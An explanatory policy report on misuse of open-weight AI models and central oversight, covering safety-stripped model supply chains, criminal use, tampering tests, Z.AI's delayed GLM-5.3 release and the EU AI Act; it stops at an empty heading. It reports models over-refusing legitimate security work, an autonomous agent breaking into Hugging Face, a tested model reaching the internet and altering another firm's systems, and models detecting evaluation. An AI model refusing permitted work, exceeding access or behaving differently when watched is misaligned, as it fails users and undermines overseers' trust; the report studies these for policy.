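# Containing distributed misuse of open-weight AI models through central oversight

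## Open weights, distributed misuse and central oversight

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computer. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI have all released models this way. Researchers use them to study how such systems work, firms use them to keep confidential data on their own premises, and speakers of smaller languages adapt them to uses that a large company might never support. But people can also remove the developer's safeguards and use the models for fraud or to make sexual images of real people, and nobody is in a position to notice. People disagree about how far a central authority can contain this kind of misuse, partly because they have different stages of a model's life in mind.

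### Renting a model and holding a copy

A model turns an input into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the fixed numbers in it. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, compared them to "knobs and dials in a machine". Training sets the weights, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with that file and some software to run it has a working model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open weights provide less than "open source" usually promises, because developers often withhold the training data and code. Without these, an outsider could not rebuild the model from scratch, but that hardly matters for misuse, since running and altering the model takes only the weights.

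Most people never handle model weights. When someone uses Claude, Anthropic's assistant, an app sends their text to computers the company controls, which run the model and send back the answer. The company can therefore screen requests and answers, keep a record of both, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking for malware. Someone with a downloaded copy runs the model on a laptop or a rented server, without the developer's involvement.

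There are intermediate options between closed and open weights. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the company's machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important threshold at public download, after which the developer can no longer update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down.

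Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers have also overridden the safeguards of closed, hosted models, sometimes through fine-tuning services. But a company that discovers such a weakness can fix it for every user at once.

### What release gives up

On release the developer loses five things:

- Logs of use. It can no longer spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful output to a person.
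- Account bans, since there are no accounts.
- Filters. These are separate programs that read requests and answers. A developer can ship them with the weights, but the person running the model can simply leave them off.
- Updates. It can publish a safer version and hope that people switch.
- Recall.

Copies of an open-weight model keep its trained refusals. However, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement from Thinking Machines, which releases such models itself, concedes that refusals are not a durable safeguard once users can customise the weights.

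In practice, the clearest loss is the ability to recall a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could have done nothing comparable with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from the host Hugging Face when the paper was written. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a more drastic case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users'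 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. A developer cannot do this with model weights that other people have already downloaded.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, because copying the files costs almost nothing and nobody keeps a register of who has them. If the developer deletes its own upload, it removes only that copy. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

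Even if some copies of a released model can never be deleted, ordinary people may have trouble finding one. Halting downloads can slow the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and describes removal by hosts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though it acknowledges that motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere. Much of the debate over central oversight is about how useful that barrier is.

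Licence terms are a weaker substitute. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

### Many actors and no leader

Distributed misuse is harmful use by many separate actors who share models and tools but have no common leader or owner. An organised fraud ring, by contrast, has people who give orders, money that moves between members and some shared equipment, so investigators who reach the centre can often disable the rest. Zhang sorts potential attackers by six attributes, and lists organisational capacity separately from technical skill and from money. In distributed misuse, organisational capacity may be close to nil, so arresting one participant does not stop the others. They still benefit from one another's work because they all draw on the same public files. For instance,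 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced about 1,800 repackaged copies, all made by other people, to one maker's 192 safety-stripped models, and found no explicit coordination behind the copying.

Misuse by criminal groups and misuse by individuals overlap, because a gang can download the same altered model as a teenager acting alone. The two problems may still call for different policing.

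The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, divides the people who can use a powerful open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on what others have made. Skilled developers have a single machine and publicly available tools for altering a model. Professional teams can retrain a model in full and engineer software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. A release reaches all four tiers at once, and the model developer cannot exclude any of them.

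How the tiers can help each other matters more than what any of them can do alone. Once one person has made a difficult alteration and published it, others can download it. For illustration, suppose five people spend a month removing a model's safeguards and 50,000 others download the result. The labour comes to about one minute per user. The difficulty of removing a safeguard is therefore an obstacle for the most capable person willing to publish the result, but a poor guide to what the average user will be able to run. That difficulty has also been falling. WYSU reported in May 2026 that a job which once took time and deep expertise had become far more accessible within a few months.

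The largest open-weight models, however, need substantial computing power just to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. An ordinary user who downloads an altered model of this size may be unable to use it unless they rent machines or someone offers the model as a service.

### Monitoring, constraint and the stages of a model's life

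Central oversight means monitoring or constraint by a body with legal authority over many actors, whether it acts on them directly or through firms it can compel. Examples include an AI regulator, an export-control office and a court. A developer that polices its own customers counts only if the law requires it to police them.

Monitoring means finding out what people do with models, while constraint means changing what they are able or willing to do. With a closed model the two usually go together, because the server that logs a request can also refuse it. With open weights, one can happen without the other. An official can count the downloads of a model whose safeguards have been removed, if it is on a public site, but has no power over copies already downloaded. A legislature can forbid a release without knowing what any particular user would have done with the model.

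Existing law leans towards monitoring rather than constraint. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, and Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. Zhang observes that on weapons and hacking risks, governments have mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic did impose a constraint, but it relied on a company that could switch off access.

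Whom a regulator can reach depends on the stage.

| Stage | What happens | Whom the law can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer produces the weights | The developer |
| Release | The developer publishes them | The developer; under the EU's code of practice, also anyone who changes a model significantly enough to count as its provider |
| Hosting | Sites store copies and serve downloads | Hosts, and redistributors whom the authorities can identify |
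| Computing | Chips run or retrain the model | Chip makers, exporters and cloud companies |
| Use | A person or firm puts the model to work | Firms that build products on it; individuals, if anyone can find them |
| Harm | Someone suffers a loss or injury | The person who caused it |

The number of parties grows steeply towards the bottom of the table, from the handful of companies that train frontier models to the users, who can be anyone. The regulator also knows more at the later stages. At the training stage nobody has yet done anything wrong, so the regulator has to act on a forecast. By the harm stage there is a victim and perhaps evidence, but it is too late to prevent the harm.

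Legal responsibility is firmest where there is a business to sue. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), companies that deploy modified models bear product liability under the EU's revised directive, hosting platforms can also be liable, and people who cause foreseeable harm through misuse at scale are liable under criminal and civil law. The paper acknowledges that liability gives commercial actors a reason to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse. Hobbyists account for a good part of distributed misuse. It is also unsettled who should be liable when one person releases a model, a second alters it and a third does harm with it, a question that both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues leave open. National borders add to the difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by an international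 group of researchers, treats open-weight risk as a shared interest of states because the models cross borders and no single developer controls them.

### Additive harm and single-event harm

Whether partial control is worth having depends on the type of harm. Harms such as fraud and sexual deepfakes are additive, meaning they grow with the number of misuses, so every misuse that a rule prevents is a gain. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), described AI-generated child sexual abuse material as increasing exponentially, and noted that people can tune even small open models to match the leading ones at persuasion.

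Single-event harm is so large that what matters is whether anyone succeeds even once. The standard example is a released pathogen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., 2026) notes that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

A small sum shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose 100,000 people try to do harm with a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is

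100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10.

Now suppose a rule cuts access tenfold, so that 10,000 people remain. The expected number falls to 1. If the harm is fraud, nine-tenths of it has gone. If the harm is a pathogen, the figure to look at is the chance of at least one success, which is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Before the rule, the probability of at least one misuse was above 99.99%. To bring it under 10%, the rule would have to cut the number of people with access a hundredfold, to about 1,000. It would be odd to call a fall from near certainty to 63% containment, though it may still be very valuable when the loss is catastrophic.

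These figures are illustrative and assume that each person's success or failure is independent of everyone else's. That assumption probably doesn't hold when people all use the same altered model, because its flaws would cause many of them to fail at once. For a given expected number of successes, this correlation makes it more likely that nobody succeeds, but also more likely that several people do.

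The sum also assumes that everyone has the same chance of success, which is probably the more misleading simplification, because barriers mostly stop the least determined people. If 1,000 of the 100,000 are determined and have a 1 in 200 chance each, and the other 99,000 have a 1 in 20,000 chance each, the expected number of successes is again about 10. A rule that stops 90% of the casual group and none of the determined group removes 89% of the people but still leaves between five and six expected successes.

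### Five positions and four questions

Proposals for oversight fall into roughly five positions, which are easiest to tell apart by the stage at which a regulator would act under each.

Control before release would require developers to test a model after altering it as an attacker might, and to withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. Supporters argue that released weights cannot be recalled, so no later decision can cover everyone.

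A second group would require hosts and distributors to remove models stripped of their safeguards or check who downloads them. The rationale is that most users cannot alter a model themselves, so it is worth targeting the places where they find models that have already been altered.

Control through chips, cloud services and export law targets the expensive hardware that large models need. The companies that make this hardware or rent it out are easier to find and regulate than the people who use it.

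Some people want the law to punish those who use a model to defraud or abuse someone, rather than restrict the model itself. This spares the many people who use altered models harmlessly, but the law then acts after the damage.

The last position is to leave weights open and strengthen defences, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Its supporters value what open models make possible. They also doubt that restrictions can hold for long, since open models trail the best closed ones by months.

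Four factual questions divide these camps, and on each of them evidence could in principle change minds.

- Do safeguards survive once anyone can alter the model? If developers could build in protections that last, many releases would be safe enough to allow, and the case for withholding weights would shrink to the most dangerous models.
- How much can a regulator see? Public downloads leave traces that an official can count, but a model running on a private computer may leave none until someone reports a harm.
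- Does closing a source reduce misuse or move it? If users follow a deleted model to another site within days, the tenfold cut in the sum above never happens.
- What happens when many people support what the regulator forbids? Plenty of those who make or download altered models regard refusals as censorship, and a rule that they think illegitimate may need far more enforcement than one they accept.

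## How models without safeguards are made, copied and used

Most people who run a safety-stripped model probably didn't make it themselves. A maker takes a released model and alters the weights until it stops refusing requests. A redistributor compresses the result and republishes it in a format that suits ordinary computers. An application builder writes a program around it, such as a chatbot or a tool for testing network security, and the program's users may not know which model it runs. The fullest account of this chain is the 2026 study by 10a Labs, which covers language models. Image models circulate partly through other sites, such as Civitai.

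### Many makers, few redistributors

Researchers at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words that makers use to advertise missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through the full output of 15 prolific makers. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). Their analysis covers January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates as false hits and sorted the rest into 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. A similar search of GitHub, where programmers publish code, found 44,705 candidates, of which 1,643 were applications that run on a stripped model, recommend one or select one by default.

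Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, and 10a Labs did not estimate its error rate, so the totals are approximate. Because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, the search probably also missed many applications in Chinese and Japanese.

At least 1,055 makers produced the originals. Most of them (61%) published only one, and the 22 most productive made 31% of all originals. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, and only 24% of makers were among them. Three redistributors produced 52% of all the copies, and the largest alone produced 36%. One of the other two claims to belong to the largest one's team, so the three may be only two independent operations.

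The difference comes from the work involved. People remove a model's refusals as a one-off project, often for a model they like. Compression follows much the same routine for every model, so a person who has automated it once can apply it to thousands. The largest redistributor has a partly automated system and a public request page, with roughly 3,000 discussions, where users ask for models to be converted. Reputation probably matters too. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) suggests that people gravitate towards suppliers they already know.

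Compression matters because of memory. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, such a model takes up

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB,

which is a lot for a laptop. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 4 GB, with some loss of accuracy, and a much cheaper machine can run it.

Ordinary open models also pass through people who repackage them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models had surged in popularity. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, an online community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. One of the three big redistributors of stripped models is an intermediary of this kind, and only 364 of the more than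 26,000 conversions it has published are of stripped models. A regulator who approached that account would be dealing with a general conversion service for which stripped models are a small part of the work.

Makers work on whatever models are popular. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Chinese models to availability, since several of the leading makers still work mainly on Western models. If that is right, and a government stopped its own companies from releasing weights, makers would probably switch to another country's models, at least while those were about as good.

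Businesses also get models from the same sources. One AI company commissioned a model with its safeguards removed from a well-known maker of such models, and hobbyists then published 73 copies of it. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either that model or the company's paid service, and at least one of them is an imitation of a criminal chatbot.

### Why easy installation mattered more than supply

Automation in late 2025 raised the monthly output of original stripped models from about 89 to about 338. Growth in applications had already sped up several months earlier, in mid-2025, so it was not simply a response to this increase in supply. Builders published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

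10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users can install models from Ollama's registry with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. The timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because a general boom in small AI projects during 2025 could have produced the same curve, and the study has no comparison group of applications built on ordinary models.

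A comparison between makers offers some further support. One family of stripped models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in the Ollama registry, and secondarily to its creator's large output of 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. The maker whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies is also well represented on Hugging Face, but its models power only 109 applications. Those 109 include some of the better-known projects, so the number of applications is an imperfect guide to how many people use a maker's models.

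Some builders let people use a model stripped of its safeguards without installing anything. The documentation of 110 applications mentions Telegram, a messaging service where users can chat with such a model as they would with any other contact.

### Why the counts differ

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face as of July 2025, more than three times the 10a Labs count, even though the 10a Labs data runs eight months later. The researchers collected 17,104 candidates and mapped which models and datasets derived from which. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, then used a neural network to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets they were related to. This method can catch a model whose maker trained it on a dataset of toxic material but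 wrote nothing about refusals.

Most of the gap disappears when compressed copies are counted the same way in both totals. They make up 8,647 of the 11,598 models, leaving 2,951 others. Since the 11,598 includes compressed copies, the comparable 10a Labs figure is 12,182, the sum of its originals, copies and blends.

The two totals are close partly by luck, because the studies cover different periods and define their subject differently. At 89 a month for 22 months, 10a Labs had only about 1,960 originals from before November 2025, whereas Lin and colleagues already had 2,951 uncompressed models in July. Lin and colleagues included models from 2022 and 2023, blends, and any model that lacks safeguards, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded entry, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model that Mistral released without moderation. This broad definition is useful for assessing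 what a criminal could download, but not for measuring how many people deliberately remove safeguards.

Sokhansanj gives a third figure, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts in September 2025, using a different keyword list and a fixed set of rules to filter the results.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Headline count | 3,471 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
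| Compressed copies | 8,164, counted separately | 8,647, included | About half the total, included |
| Method of sorting | AI classifier | Links between related models | Fixed rules |

The supply of models without safeguards has kept growing. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method of removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024, though the figure may well include repackaged copies.

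### From downloads to users

The number of model repositories is a poor guide to how much models are used. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fewer than 200 downloads made up more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of downloads. Sokhansanj found a similar concentration among models stripped of their safeguards, where 20 accounts served 85.8% of downloads. The stripped models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model.

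Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate the numbers, especially for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face does not publish figures per user, so nobody outside Hugging Face can correct for these errors.

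It isn't clear how much of the downloading goes through redistributors. In Sokhansanj's data, the largest redistributor alone had 21.5% of downloads, but compressed models had only 10.1%, despite making up 47.5% of repositories. The 10.1% would suggest that most people download the originals and that the copying matters less than 10a Labs thinks, but it is probably too low. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many of the redistributor's copies were counted as uncompressed, which is quite possible because Sokhansanj counted a repository that way whenever its labels didn't show whether it was compressed.

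All three counts also omit private copies, which searches of public sites can't find. The studies therefore give a reasonable picture of which models are publicly available, a rough idea of which ones people download, and almost no information about how people use them.

### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues looked for criminal use in three places. They first collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services. They identified the underlying models of 65 by checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and found that 52 used at least one model from their list. Of those 52, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code; some offered more than one service. Next, they searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced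 users explained how to build one. Finally, they found 229 applications on GitHub and judged 14 of them malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling.

The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but its classification yields 57 (43 on the web and 14 on GitHub), plus any in the forum listings. "Malicious" is also used broadly, since the classification includes erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity, although much of it is legal between adults in many countries. But on one role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, some users worked around the operator's rules to write scenarios that implied the sexual abuse of children.

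The small number of forum listings is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because one listing can reach many readers and a criminal with a working model has little reason to advertise it. The search also relied on the names of known models, so it would miss listings for renamed ones.

These counts don't measure harm. An application on GitHub may have no users, and neither study linked any victim to a stripped model. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. WYSU cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. This is evidence that someone was interested, or wanted to appear so, but it doesn't establish whether the answers were accurate, whether a search engine would have done as well, or whether the person meant to act on them.

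### The ambiguous majority

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications in its study (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises contracts counts as ambiguous if it runs on a stripped model. General chatbots make up 37% of the total and document-processing programs 16%. 10a Labs justifies the classification by saying that builders removed the safety constraints deliberately. But it also found that a stripped model can be installed with one command, so some builders may have chosen one simply because it was easy to install.

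The explicitly malicious group is also not clear-cut. It includes applications for hacking, fraud and malware, and for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of adult fiction. The two security professionals who reviewed the GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues judged about 6% malicious and described most of the rest as benign. Different samples and dates may explain some of the gap between 6% and 25%, but different definitions probably explain a lot of it.

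Any such classification is hard to apply to security tools. To find weaknesses in its network before a criminal does, a company may hire someone to run a program that looks for them and writes code to exploit them. A criminal may run the same program against the same company. The difference is whether the company gave permission, and the program's code and instructions contain no record of that. Lin and colleagues, for example, classed a commercial assistant as a hacking service, although its makers market it as a "co-pilot" for cybersecurity. Its home page gave them some grounds, since it displayed sample requests for attack code, but a professional tester might make those requests too.

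The 10a Labs data includes 257 security tools, but the study does not report how many of them were classified as malicious. If all 257 were classified as malicious but are legitimate, the malicious share of applications falls from 25% to 9%. If none were classified as malicious but all are, it rises to 41%. The true share is almost certainly between these figures, which is a wide range to base a policy on.

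Defenders have reasons to want a model that refuses less. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), three safety-trained models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers make the same claim. The models date from 2024 and the refusal rates include vague answers, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

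Safeguards can still block legitimate security work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, but the providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. For this job, at least, they needed a model under their own control, but the developer's ordinary release was enough and they did not have to remove its safeguards.

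## The case for control before release

Hugging Face's staff could run GLM-5.2 on their own machines because its developer, Z.AI, had judged it safe to publish. Supporters of control before release think a developer should not make that judgement alone. They want the law to require tests of the most capable models before anyone can download them, and some want a regulator to be able to refuse a release.

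### The argument

Before release, one identifiable company controls every copy of a model. Inspectors can visit that company and courts can fine it. A day after release, the same file may be on thousands of computers. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, calls publication "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability cannot take the model back, so anyone who wants to weigh that risk has to do it before release.

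Harris, a former Meta employee, also argues that hundreds or even thousands of armies, intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorist groups have the people and hardware to misuse a leading model, but very few could train one. A release gives the rest a model they could not have made. Harris compares limiting releases to nuclear non-proliferation, where keeping the weapons in few hands is worthwhile even though nobody can abolish them.

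The argument also assumes that little of the developer's safety work survives release. If others can strip the safeguards, a developer that publishes the model in effect publishes every version that someone could make from it.

Finally, developers left to themselves make different decisions about safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the model for more safety tests, then published the weights after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have had good reasons to think their models safe, but outsiders had to take their word for it. The paper calls each new open-weight model released without better safeguards and shared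 standards "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues more simply that open-weight models should face the same tests as closed ones. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version, since this kind of accident could happen with either an open or a closed model.

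A common objection is that tests are pointless if users can remove the developer's safeguards. Testing the model with those safeguards removed is a better reply than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. That is true but a weak answer, because the company can repair a closed model for everyone.

### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

In ordinary testing, evaluators send a model requests and read its answers. This can miss abilities when the model refuses a request, so it gives only a lower bound on the harm the model could help cause. In a tampering test, evaluators first alter a copy of the model to make it as dangerous as they can, then measure what it does. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training copies to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions.

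Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before any frontier open-weight release. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal workings. An auditor who can only query the model would know less about it than an attacker who downloads it.

The results of a tampering test depend on how hard the testers try. For example, according to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning real software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-resourced group might have made a similar improvement without Z.AI. Testers would have needed to put in something like Z.AI's effort to predict this improvement, and Z.AI says the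 skill developed faster than it expected.

Tse and colleagues would require new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, the tools it can use or the way it is released. This rule would have applied to GLM-5.3, but not to a private group's version of GLM-5.2. They also warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust.

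Once a model has been tested, someone has to decide whether it can be released. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must take extra precautions or hold the model back. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can tolerate a somewhat dangerous skill because its filters and account bans reduce the risk, but it can't rely on those safeguards once the weights are published.

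Tse and colleagues would set the level by considering together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, its most dangerous capabilities, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a biological skill may be tolerable only where suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Since published weights reach every country at once, the level should arguably be low enough for the least prepared country. But Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" and give no formula, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the level.

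### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer has tried to reduce it.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others strip or retrain | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosts take further measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers or approved users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates a full release |
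| Red | Crosses a line set for a particular field, such as cyberattacks or biology | Suspends or postpones release |

If a model turns out, after its release, to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer do much, and everyone else has to respond.

The yellow zone is the difficult one because a developer loses its customer checks and filters when it publishes the weights. Most yellow-zone options therefore amount to delaying publication or giving the weights only to people the developer has approved. Approved users can leak the weights, but a small group is easier to trace than the public.

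A model can move from yellow to green if further tests show that it is less dangerous than the developer feared, or if defenders use the time to fix what it could attack. Waiting alone is not enough to change its zone. The framework is voluntary, and the developer decides which zone its own model belongs in.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.AI then opened the model to more users through its own service and published the weights on 28 August.

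The company had some reason for caution. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, so Brockman was not a neutral observer.

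There was evidence on the other side from July, when the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. However, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% in Z.AI's run of the benchmark, so its failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

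*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell what the two weeks achieved. Two weeks is probably enough for security partners to find an alarming ability that Z.AI had missed. It is a short time for repairing software, because maintainers have to write the fixes and thousands of organisations then have to install them. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects.

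Cornelißen doubts that the release helped attackers much. Even the most compressed version takes up 217 GB, and anyone with a machine that can run it could have afforded a $20 subscription to a closed model. But Cornelißen doesn't account for the registration that companies require for access to their closed models' strongest hacking abilities.

Z.AI kept one condition in the licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This covers large cloud providers, who would probably have obeyed a licence anyway. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control what anyone else did with the published weights. Hugging Face's page for the model showed 410,074 downloads in one month.

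### European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It applies to any such model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

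Providers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from supplying technical documentation to the authorities or to firms that build on the model. Their remaining duties, which AI Tech Connect's *What changes on 2 August 2026* lists as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, do little to address misuse.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, whatever the licence. Many also follow a code of practice under which they carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

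The size of the model therefore matters a great deal. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23,

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Eight billion weights is also the most common size among the safety-stripped models in Sokhansanj's data. Europe's strictest duties thus apply to the models most relevant to a catastrophe and largely miss the small ones that many people alter and run at home.

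Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Tse and colleagues explain. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. A regulator could still argue that removing them from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, but would then have to find the person who did it, who may be a pseudonymous hobbyist on another continent.

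The Act doesn't require a provider to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model afterwards. Such an order would work on a hosted service, but once the weights are published it could do little beyond closing the official download page. Much therefore depends on what officials learn before release. The Commission notes that its AI Office had already spent a year receiving information from providers and discussing with them how to improve their risk assessments.

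The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, adds a narrower rule against AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. This prohibition applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It addresses an additive harm directly, regardless of how much computing power went into the model.

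### American law

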